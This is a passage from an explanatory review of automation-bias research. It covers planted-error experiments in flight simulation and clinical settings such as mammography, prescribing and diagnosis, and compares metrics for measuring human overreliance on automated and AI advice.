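Aids that sound alarms or offer diagnoses require a response from the person using them. Other automation fixes problems by itself, and the person has to step in only when it fails to do so. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked whether people become worse at noticing these failures when the automation always behaves the same way.

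*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults. The participants used a flight simulation much like the one that Bagheri and Jamieson later analysed. They did a tracking task and a fuel task while an automated system corrected most gauge malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block.

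For half of the participants, the system's reliability was constant, and it corrected either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to deal with any malfunctions it missed.

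Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected 82%. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they practised the task by hand. This unaided baseline makes it unlikely that one group was better at reading gauges. The difference in detecting automation failures was statistically significant in every block except the first.

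The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. Participants who had worked with automation of constant reliability caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other participants.

When the automation's reliability was constant, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were not significantly better at catching them than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected people to form a lasting view of unchanging automation early on, and the results fit that account. The results also mean that a less reliable aid does not necessarily make people more watchful.

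The word "complacency" in the title is open to Moray and Inagaki's objection that missed failures don't prove that anyone looked too rarely. In a second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So people missed many failures only when they had other work to do and the automation was monitoring the gauges for them. That fits complacency, but it also fits a sensible decision to look mostly at the tasks that weren't automated.

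### How often the aid should fail

Real aids may err far less often than the ones in these experiments. A researcher who copies a realistic error rate, however, will collect very little data. Suppose that an aid errs at random on 2% of tasks and each participant does 20 tasks. The chance that a participant meets no error at all is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about 67 out of 100 participants would provide no evidence about how people respond to wrong advice. The whole group would meet about 40 errors. If the aid erred on 10% of tasks, only about 12 participants would meet no error, and the group would meet about 200.

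Frequent errors provide more data, but they also alert people. Someone who catches the aid in a mistake on the third task may check it carefully on the remaining 17. The researcher would then underestimate how much that person would rely on an aid that errs 2% of the time.

Experiments have settled on very different compromises.

| Experiment | Share of events on which the aid erred | Errors that each aided participant met |
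|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | 12% | 12 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant low reliability | 44% | 70 before the automation was off |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant high reliability | 12.5% | 20 before the automation was off |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | About 5% | 1 |

In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman also used a single failure, in the automation that monitored the engine during a half-hour simulated flight. Only about half of the participants who had other tasks to do noticed it. Participants were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

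A single failure is closer to an operator's ordinary work, but it gives the researcher only one yes-or-no result per person. In the control-room experiment by Manzey and colleagues, three groups of 14 students each used a different kind of aid, and five, six and seven students in the respective groups followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of aid, but with groups this small, the rates would have had to differ by nearly 40 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence against Sarter and Schroeder's finding that aids that tell people what to do are riskier.

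Planting more errors per person only partly makes up for recruiting fewer people. Twelve responses from one inattentive student resemble one another, so they carry less information than single responses from twelve students. A small sample can also hide large differences between people. In Skitka's first experiment, 23% of aided students followed all six wrong directives, while one student followed none.

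Researchers who want to learn how people respond to an error can give every participant exactly one, at the same point and after a run of correct advice, instead of leaving its timing to chance. With 20 tasks and 100 participants, this yields 100 observations rather than 40, and no participant has seen the aid fail before. Researchers who need several errors per person can report the first one separately.

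Telling participants beforehand that the aid makes mistakes is fair and gives them a reason to check, but it may also make them more suspicious than they would be at work. Their expectations of the aid can also differ from their experience of it. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (*Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, 2023) separated the two in simulated air traffic control by varying how reliable people expected the automation to be before its only failure.

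### Is the first failure special?

Some researchers suspect a "first-failure effect," in which people handle an aid's first failure much worse than later ones. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, link overreliance to the long period of faultless performance that often comes before a first failure. If the effect is real, an experiment with a single error shows how people respond when they are least prepared, and averaging over a dozen errors makes people look more careful than they were at the start.

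Some of the evidence supports this. In earlier experiments with the simulated life-support system, Bahner and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept diagnoses without checking them properly if they had never seen the aid fail, for example in training. Manzey and colleagues followed this up with 88 engineering students in four groups. The aid gave every group a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either five or 20 correct ones. Two of the groups had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning.

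Unlike a single-failure study, this design separates the effect of having seen a failure from the effect of a long run of good advice. The researchers concluded that seeing the aid fail affected people more strongly than seeing it work properly.

A simple first-failure effect does not easily explain the results of the participants in the gauge-watching experiment whose automation had constant reliability. Their automation failed at least twice in every ten-minute block, yet their detection rate stayed low for well over an hour. If one failure were enough to put people on guard, their detection rate should have risen after the first block.

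The difference may be whether people found out that the automation had failed. In the gauge-watching task, a malfunction that nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds, and participants received feedback only when they responded correctly. Someone could miss repeated failures and still believe the automation was working. In the life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red until the student ordered the right repair, so anyone who followed a wrong diagnosis soon learned that it was wrong.

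Molloy and Parasuraman found that people missed late failures more often than early ones. Participants who met the failure late had seen the automation work properly for longer, but they had also had longer to get tired, so either could explain the result.

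## Testing clinicians with wrong advice

Medical researchers adapted the planted-error design by giving clinicians scans, prescriptions or written case histories along with an aid's advice, some of it wrong. They have less control than researchers who use a simulator and can decide whether its engine is on fire. A scan comes from a real patient, whose diagnosis may be uncertain and whose tumour may be hard for anyone to see.

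Some researchers invent the advice and choose the cases where it is wrong, while others use a real product and pick cases on which it errs. A real product tends to err on hard cases, and clinicians would do worse on those even without it.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Fifty professional readers had examined 180 cases with and without the software, and on average it made no significant difference. It had both good and bad effects, which varied with the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case, according to AuntMinnie's *CARS report*, an article on a radiology news site. But the software had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial,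 too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, half of them cancers. The software had correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, marked only the wrong place in 11 cases, and marked nothing in the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial examined these cases with the software's marks and decided which women to recall for more tests. They missed so many cancers that the researchers couldn't tell whether the software had misled them or the cases were unusually hard. To find out, they had 19 other readers examine the same cases without the software.

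| Case | Correct decisions without the software | Correct decisions with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, left unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, marked | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, left unmarked | 88% | 94% |

Readers with the software detected 81% of the correctly marked cancers and 21% of the unmarked ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. The gap was 44 points in the second group, who never saw the marks, so most of the 60-point gap reflects how hard the cases were. It is fairer to compare the two groups on the unmarked cancers, where readers detected 46% without the software and 21% with it.

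This comparison is weaker because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant, and they recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance lowered their scores by nine points on every kind of cancer, the missing marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points. According to *The message matters* (2024), several other experiments have also found that people miss more cancers when the software fails to highlight them than when they have no software.

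Readers had some reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. In an earlier evaluation, the software placed an average of about two marks per case, so an unmarked mammogram could be more informative than a marked one. Readers with the software were also significantly better at clearing healthy women whose mammograms it had left unmarked.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways missing marks could lead to missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have seen something odd and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

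### Prescriptions with right, wrong and no alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* avoided the problem of unmatched groups by testing every student under every condition. Each of the 120 medical students prescribed for nine invented patients, three with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. The researchers randomly varied which patients came with which alerts, so that the hard cases wouldn't all fall under one condition.

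Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. Correct alerts warned about it. In the wrong-alert condition, the software warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the built-in drug reference.

| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
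|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the prescribing mistake (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Including an unaided condition let the researchers separate the benefit of correct alerts from the harm of wrong ones. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut the share of missed mistakes by about 41 percentage points, and wrong alerts raised it by about 29. Without the unaided condition, the researchers would have found a difference of about 70 points between the two kinds of alerts, but could not have told how much was benefit and how much was harm. The unaided condition also provides a baseline for commission errors, because students sometimes withheld a safe medicine when no alert had warned them against it.

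However, the experiment can't show how much harm a missing alert does by itself, because the software always made both errors on the same patient. A student who accepted the false alert may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. The alerts were also wrong for half of the patients who had them, which is more often than "occasionally" suggests.

The students missed almost half of the mistakes when they worked unaided, and only seven of them reported any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced doctors might rely less on the alerts. Interrupting the students or giving them longer case histories made no significant difference to how often wrong alerts misled them. But the unaided students missed about as many mistakes in the long histories as in the short ones, so the long ones may not have been much harder.

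Researchers also report the harm from wrong advice as a risk ratio, the error rate with wrong advice divided by the error rate without an aid. Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%, according to a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026). They calculated this risk ratio of 1.26 from only four studies. At that ratio, if 40 out of 100 clinicians would get a case wrong without an aid, about 50 would get it wrong with wrong advice.

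In the prescribing experiment, the ratio was 77.8 / 49.1 ≈ 1.6 for missed mistakes and 64.3 / 7.4 ≈ 8.7 for withheld medicines. The second ratio is high largely because students seldom withheld a safe medicine unprompted. Because the ratio depends heavily on how often clinicians make the same mistake unaided, a hospital can't use the pooled figure of 1.26 to predict the harm from its own software.

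### Comparing right advice with wrong advice

One of the best-known recent experiments had no unaided condition. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing and categorising findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

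| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results compare accuracy under right advice with accuracy under wrong advice, so they don't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, although people often describe them that way. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 75% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions barely helped them, and wrong ones lowered their accuracy by about 55 points. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 40 points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The results fit both possibilities. They do show that the suggestions strongly influenced the ratings, provided that the mammograms with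 wrong suggestions were not much harder than the others.

The difference between very experienced radiologists and the rest is also less certain than it looks, because only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. Such an aid would be close to useless. The inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of those 40 mammograms correctly. If they had responded in the same way to an aid that was wrong 2% of the time, they would have rated about 78% correctly.

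They might not respond the same way, though, because frequent errors can make people more wary. On the other hand, a radiologist whose ratings affect no patient may take less care than she would at work. The 19.8% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for ordinary practice.

It's also unclear how much the results depend on the advice coming from AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. That counts against Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated aids.

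### A deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested wrong advice on a much larger group. Physician's Weekly reports that 457 clinicians read cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI predictions, then six with them. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had systematically biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations of the predictions.

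Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time, according to a summary titled *JAMA Impact of AI On Diagnosis*. The standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and the biased model without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

These effects are much smaller than the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, partly because they were measured from an unaided baseline and so leave out whatever good advice adds. The choice of baseline can't be the whole reason, because even the gap between the standard and biased models was only about 13 points for clinicians who saw explanations. The tasks also differed, since clinicians assessing three possible causes using a patient's history, test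 results and X-ray have more to go on than the model's prediction.

The unaided baseline here comes from different patients, whom clinicians always saw first. It is a fair baseline only if those patients were about as hard to diagnose as the later ones and clinicians did not improve with practice.

### The same readers with and without the aid

Several recent studies have had clinicians read the same cases twice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme on 60 mammograms. The readers assessed the mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these alone but only 39% with the system.

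Differences between groups of readers can't explain this result, though they might explain the one in the study by Alberdi and colleagues. But everyone worked alone first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have contributed.

The system also wrongly marked 14 mammograms of healthy women, but readers made better decisions on these with the system than without it. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these women when working alone and 39% with the system. The system gave each suspicious region a score out of 100 and displayed every region that scored at least 10. The researchers counted the system's marks on healthy women as false alarms, but readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something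 suspicious on her mammogram when working alone, but only two did with the system. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone, which would lower cancer detection and clear more healthy women.

Other researchers have found clearer harm from false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study is better evidence than the mammogram ratings that experience can protect people from wrong advice, because its readers also worked unaided, though there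 were very few readers.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested subtler errors by shifting 30% of an AI system's mammogram ratings by one category. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports, six radiologists read 200 mammograms without help, with the ratings, and with the ratings plus heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the system. When radiologists saw a wrong rating before making their own decision, they followed it 36.1% of the time. With heatmaps, the figure fell to 17.8%.

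The way the errors were planted may explain why this looks like much stronger support for explanations than the Michigan study provides. If the heatmaps still reflected the system's original analysis, they may have conflicted with the altered ratings and given the errors away. When a real system makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis. To test explanations, researchers therefore need errors the system actually made, or fake explanations that match the fake errors.

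Studies that use real errors often have very few of them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to decide from children's real case records whether each child had autism. Software that picks out signs of autism in the text suggested a diagnosis for half of the cases. Trainees were right 68.75% of the time when the software was right and 0% when it was wrong, but the paper's percentages imply that the 0% comes from only four decisions. All the wrong suggestions concerned two children, so the result could easily reflect something unusual about their records. Fully trained clinicians did slightly better when the software was wrong than when it was right, which is more likely to be due to chance or the choice of cases than to any benefit of bad advice.

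### Disputed diagnoses and invisible tumours

All these results depend on knowing the right answer. The researchers in the prescribing experiment could be confident of it, because they wrote the cases themselves and chose medicines that were clearly dangerous or clearly safe. The right answer is harder to establish for scans. Alberdi and colleagues knew from biopsies which women had cancer, but a biopsy doesn't show whether a reader could have seen the tumour on the mammogram. They asked six experienced readers to look again at the 30 cancers, this time with information about where each tumour was. Alberdi and colleagues concluded from these readers' judgements that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram.

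With those six excluded, readers working alone detected 54% of the unmarked cancers and readers with the software detected 33%. The gap shrank only from 25 points to 21, so invisible tumours don't explain the main result.

The scoring may have overstated how well the unaided readers detected cancer. Readers got credit for recalling a woman with cancer even if they were worried about a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. No reader using the software recalled the women with two of the cancers, but six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. Several of the experienced readers could not see these two cancers even with a magnifying glass. If the software made readers less likely to recall women over harmless spots, it would have lowered their scores on these cancers without causing them to overlook any tumour.

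*Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (2026), a Japanese study of mammography software, treats invisible tumours differently. Two radiologists agreed on a reference rating for each case, and they rated an image as negative if the tumour left no trace on it. An all-clear from the software would then count as correct, although the woman had cancer. This rule is sensible for judging whether a reader relied too much on the software, since nobody could have caught the error from the image, but it would undercount the cancers that screening misses.

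Written cases raise the same problem when they leave out information. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), 22 physicians read 16 cases, half of them with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. The list lacked the confirmed diagnosis in eight cases. The cases gave only the patient's history and vital signs, yet the diagnoses included a collapsed lung, which doctors usually confirm with a scan. A physician who missed such a diagnosis may have lacked evidence rather than relied too much on the list.

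A rating such as BI-RADS is even less directly tied to a patient's care than a diagnosis is. Experts can reasonably differ by one category, so researchers may count a defensible judgement as an error. A study that scores only the ratings may also record a success when wrong advice has made the treatment plan worse. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 trainee radiologists assessed 15 synthetic breast cases with AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate.

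### Clinicians who know they are being tested

Clinicians behave differently in a test, partly because they expect to find disease. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread mammograms from routine screening at a Swedish hospital, in a set where half the women had cancer. In the original screening, radiologists detected 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the test, without AI, they detected 81% but cleared only 67%. With AI, they detected 75% and cleared 86%.

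The unaided baseline in a test like this therefore differs from how the same radiologists would perform at work. Both groups in the study by Alberdi and colleagues saw the same unusually high share of cancers, so that share alone can't explain the difference between their results. But it could have made the difference larger or smaller than it would be in a clinic.

What clinicians expect of the aid also matters. The readers in that study knew from the earlier trial that the software detected most cancers, and the researchers hid that it would miss two-thirds of the cancers in this test. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful. These readers overrelied on the software by the outcome standard. But given what they knew, they had reason to treat a lack of marks as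 stronger evidence of health than it was in this test, so an ideal decision-maker with the same information might also have missed some of the cancers.

Only a trial in real clinics can show how an aid affects patients when its errors are as rare as usual. The largest such trial that Sánchez discusses is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two people. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. These results are good for the patients as a group, but they don't show how many cancers a reader missed because the AI had found nothing.

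## Comparing decisions before and after advice

In a two-stage design, researchers record each person's decision before and after showing the aid's advice, so they can count how often the advice changes a decision and how often the change helps. They can turn these counts into a score in many ways. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance, eight measured agreement and eight measured switching. Researchers can judge the same person very differently depending on which score they use.

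Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 200 X-rays shows a fracture, once before seeing an aid's answer and once after. She never changes an answer that the aid agrees with.

| | Aid right (160 X-rays) | Aid wrong (40 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer is right | 112 | 28 |
| Her first answer is wrong | 48 | 12 |
| She disagrees with the aid at first | 48 | 28 |
| She switches to the aid's answer | 36 | 14 |
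| Her final answer is right | 148 | 14 |
| Her final answer matches the aid's | 148 | 26 |

Her final answers are right on 162 X-rays, or 81%, compared with 70% for her first answers and 80% for the aid. She therefore does better with the aid than she did alone, and slightly better than the aid alone.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the aid's:

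agreement rate = matching final answers / all final answers = 174 / 200 = 87%

Most of this agreement has nothing to do with the advice, because 124 of her first answers (62%) already matched the aid's. Researchers who want to focus on errors can do the same calculation for wrong advice only:

agreement with wrong advice = wrong advice matched / all wrong advice = 26 / 40 = 65%

This still includes the 12 X-rays that she got wrong before she saw the advice. To leave them out, researchers can count only harmful switches, in which she changes a right answer to the aid's wrong one. She made 14 harmful switches, which is 35% of the 40 cases of wrong advice, but 50% of the 28 in which she started with the right answer.

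The switch rate covers every initial disagreement, whichever side was right:

switch rate = switches to the aid's answer / initial disagreements = (36 + 14) / (48 + 28) = 50 / 76 ≈ 66%

A researcher could report any of the following figures as the doctor's "overreliance".

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the aid's | 174 / 200 | 87% |
| Initial disagreements in which she switches | 50 / 76 | 66% |
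| Wrong advice that her final answer matches | 26 / 40 | 65% |
| Right first answers that she gives up when the aid is wrong | 14 / 28 | 50% |
| Wrong advice that leads her to give up a right answer | 14 / 40 | 35% |
| X-rays on which she gives up a right answer for a wrong one | 14 / 200 | 7% |

The top two figures should not be called overreliance, because they would be the same if every switch had been an improvement. The other four all measure something real, but different factors affect them. If the aid made a tenth as many errors and the doctor behaved the same way, the 7% would fall to 0.7% and the three figures above it would not change.

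The 35% also depends on how accurate she is without help. Suppose a more skilled colleague starts out right on 38 of the 40 X-rays and also gives up half of her right answers. The colleague makes a harmful switch in 19 of the 40 wrong-advice cases, or 48%, and looks more overreliant only because she had more right answers to lose. The 50% is therefore better for comparing people of different skill, and the 35% is better for estimating how much damage each piece of wrong advice does.

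Some researchers instead measure accuracy on the cases where the person and the aid initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports this alongside agreement and switching. The doctor ends up right in 50 of her 76 disagreements, because she switches to right advice 36 times and rejects wrong advice 14 times. Her switch rate is also 50 of 76, but it counts a different set of X-rays. If she had always accepted the aid's answer, she would have been right in 48.

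### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues describe the disagreements with two rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 36 / 48 = 75%

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 14 / 28 = 50%

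The ideal is 100% on both, but people can reach it only if they can recognise the aid's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people might learn, from random errors, which don't. If all the errors were random, the doctor could do no better than accept every answer the aid gave. Her relative AI reliance would be 100%, her relative self-reliance would be 0%, and she would get 80% of the X-rays right.

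She does better than the aid because of her relative self-reliance, even though it is only 50%. By sometimes rejecting the aid's advice, she keeps 14 right answers that she would otherwise have lost and misses 12 chances to correct a mistake. She therefore gets two more X-rays right than the aid does, a difference of one percentage point.

Reporting only one of the rates can make a change look like a pure improvement. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with an AI's help. When explanations were shown with confidence scores, people resisted wrong advice more often (higher relative self-reliance) but also rejected more of the advice that would have corrected them (lower relative AI reliance).

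A single combined score can also improve when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The overall rate rose because explanations made people accept more advice, and most of the advice was right.

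Schemmer and colleagues' two rates also each use only a fraction of the data. The doctor's relative self-reliance comes from 28 of her 200 X-rays, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. A participant who sees ten cases, as in many online experiments, might get wrong advice after a correct initial answer only once or twice.

### When the answer is a number

Many decisions are estimates, such as a price or a dose, and people often settle somewhere between their own figure and the aid's. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which Eckhardt and colleagues trace to the psychology of advice-taking:

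weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a nurse needs a patient's weight to work out a dose. She guesses 60 kg, the aid estimates 80 kg, and she settles on 65 kg. Her weight of advice is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. It would be 0 if she had kept her guess and 1 if she had adopted the aid's estimate. If she had moved away from the advice to 55 kg, it would be −0.25. Some researchers take the absolute values of the two differences, which changes this last result to 0.25, the same score she got for moving partway toward the advice.

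The weight of advice doesn't show whether she used the advice well. If the patient weighs 60 kg, she should have ignored it, and if he weighs 80 kg, she should have followed it completely. Over many patients, there is a best average weight. If her errors and the aid's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, it is

s² / (s² + t²)

where s is the typical size of her errors and t is the typical size of the aid's. If they are equally accurate, she should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If her errors are typically twice as large, she should give it 0.8. A study can compare people with this benchmark if it records the true values.

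For a yes-or-no question, the weight of advice is 1 if the person switches and 0 if she doesn't. It is undefined when her first answer matches the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. The doctor's average over the 76 X-rays where her first answer differed from the advice is 50 / 76, which is her switch rate.

### How reliance limits accuracy

If someone accepts more answers than the aid gets right, some of the accepted answers must be wrong. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) therefore define overreliance on yes-or-no questions as an agreement rate, or "adherence", above the aid's accuracy. The doctor agrees with the aid 87% of the time and the aid is 80% accurate, so she overrelies by this definition and must have accepted at least 14 wrong answers.

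An agreement rate equal to the aid's accuracy does not prove that reliance was appropriate. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of a person who accepts seven of ten recommendations from an AI that is right on seven. She gets everything right if she accepts exactly the seven correct recommendations, but only 40% right if the seven she accepts include all three wrong ones.

In general, a person's agreement rate and the aid's accuracy set limits on how accurate her final decisions can be. If A is the agreement rate, P is the aid's accuracy and A is at least as large as P, then final accuracy must be between

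A + P − 100% and 100% + P − A

The doctor rejects 26 of the aid's answers, so her accuracy could have been anywhere from 67% to 93%. She would have got 134 X-rays right if all 26 answers had been right, and 186 if all 26 had been wrong.

Final accuracy also limits the agreement rate only to a range. An accuracy of 81% is compatible with any agreement rate from 61% to 99%. A doctor could get 162 X-rays right by rejecting only two answers, both wrong, or by rejecting 78 answers, including all 40 wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, even though the doctor accepts 38 wrong answers in the first and none in the second.

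This makes it easy to misread an experiment on explanations or other changes to an aid. If a person can't tell right advice from wrong advice, her expected accuracy is

A × P + (1 − A) × (1 − P)

With an aid that is right 80% of the time, this comes to 20% + 0.6 × A. Raising her agreement rate from 62% to 87% would raise her accuracy from about 57% to 72% even if her judgement didn't improve. An explanation that is merely persuasive could produce this gain.

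Schoeffer and colleagues propose a separate score for the quality of reliance, called Q. It is 0 if the person's accuracy is the lowest possible for her agreement rate and 1 if it is the highest possible. For the doctor,

Q = (81 − 67) / (93 − 67) ≈ 0.54

When the agreement rate is above the aid's accuracy, Q is the share of rejected answers that were wrong. The doctor rejected 26 answers, 14 of which were wrong. Someone who rejected 26 answers at random would have a Q of 0.2 on average and would get about 72% of the X-rays right.

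Only about four points of the gap between 72% and 81% come from the doctor choosing well when to switch. Her first answers were already better than chance, so if she had made her 50 switches at random among the 76 disagreements, she would still have got about 77% right with the same agreement rate. Schoeffer and colleagues designed their framework for studies in which people see the advice from the start, so it doesn't account for first answers.

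### Influence on 330 clinicians

Two groups can agree with an aid equally often even if the aid changed many decisions in one group and almost none in the other. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from an analysis of more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. The decisions came from four studies, on knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces (ECGs) and endoscopy videos. Each study's clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

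| Measure | MRI | X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the AI's | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| All decisions switched to the AI's answer | 3% | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI between the first and final decisions, corrected for agreement expected by chance. If half of the answers in the fracture example were "yes", chance agreement would be 50%. The doctor's corrected agreement would rise from (62 − 50) / 50 = 0.24 to (87 − 50) / 50 = 0.74, which gives an index of 0.50.

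Agreement was nearly the same in the two studies, but the index was 0.00 in the MRI study and 0.27 in the X-ray study. The radiologists who read the MRI scans mostly agreed with the AI because both were right about 80% of the time. The X-ray result is much less certain because it comes from seven orthopaedists who looked at 12 images each.

The two ratios in the table compare good and bad responses to disagreement. Automation bias, in this narrow sense, is

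[h / (N − h)] ÷ [k / (N − k)]

where h is the number of harmful switches, k is the number of right answers that people kept despite wrong advice, and N is the number of all cases. The doctor has 14 of each, so her ratio is 1. Campagner and colleagues write that a ratio of 1 corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0, but by their own formula it corresponds to 50%. The self-anchoring ratio is the equivalent for right advice. It compares how often people stuck to a wrong answer with how often they corrected it.

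Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to Schemmer and colleagues' rates partly because the ratios use the whole sample, which they expect to make the estimates more precise. That advantage is doubtful because cases in which the person and the aid agree affect the score but contain no information about how the person handles disagreement. The doctor's self-anchoring ratio is 0.29. If she had also read 800 easy X-rays on which she and the aid agreed, it would be 0.33, even though she would have handled every disagreement the same way.

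Their score for appropriate reliance uses confidence ratings to get information from cases where the person and the AI agree. If both are right, the case counts as appropriate only if the person becomes more confident. If both are wrong and she keeps her answer, it counts only if she becomes less confident. This is a sensible way to detect influence that doesn't change a decision, but it makes the score depend heavily on the ratings. The doctor handled 50 disagreements well, which alone gives her 25%. Her score could range from 25% to 87%, depending on how her confidence changed on 124 other X-rays.

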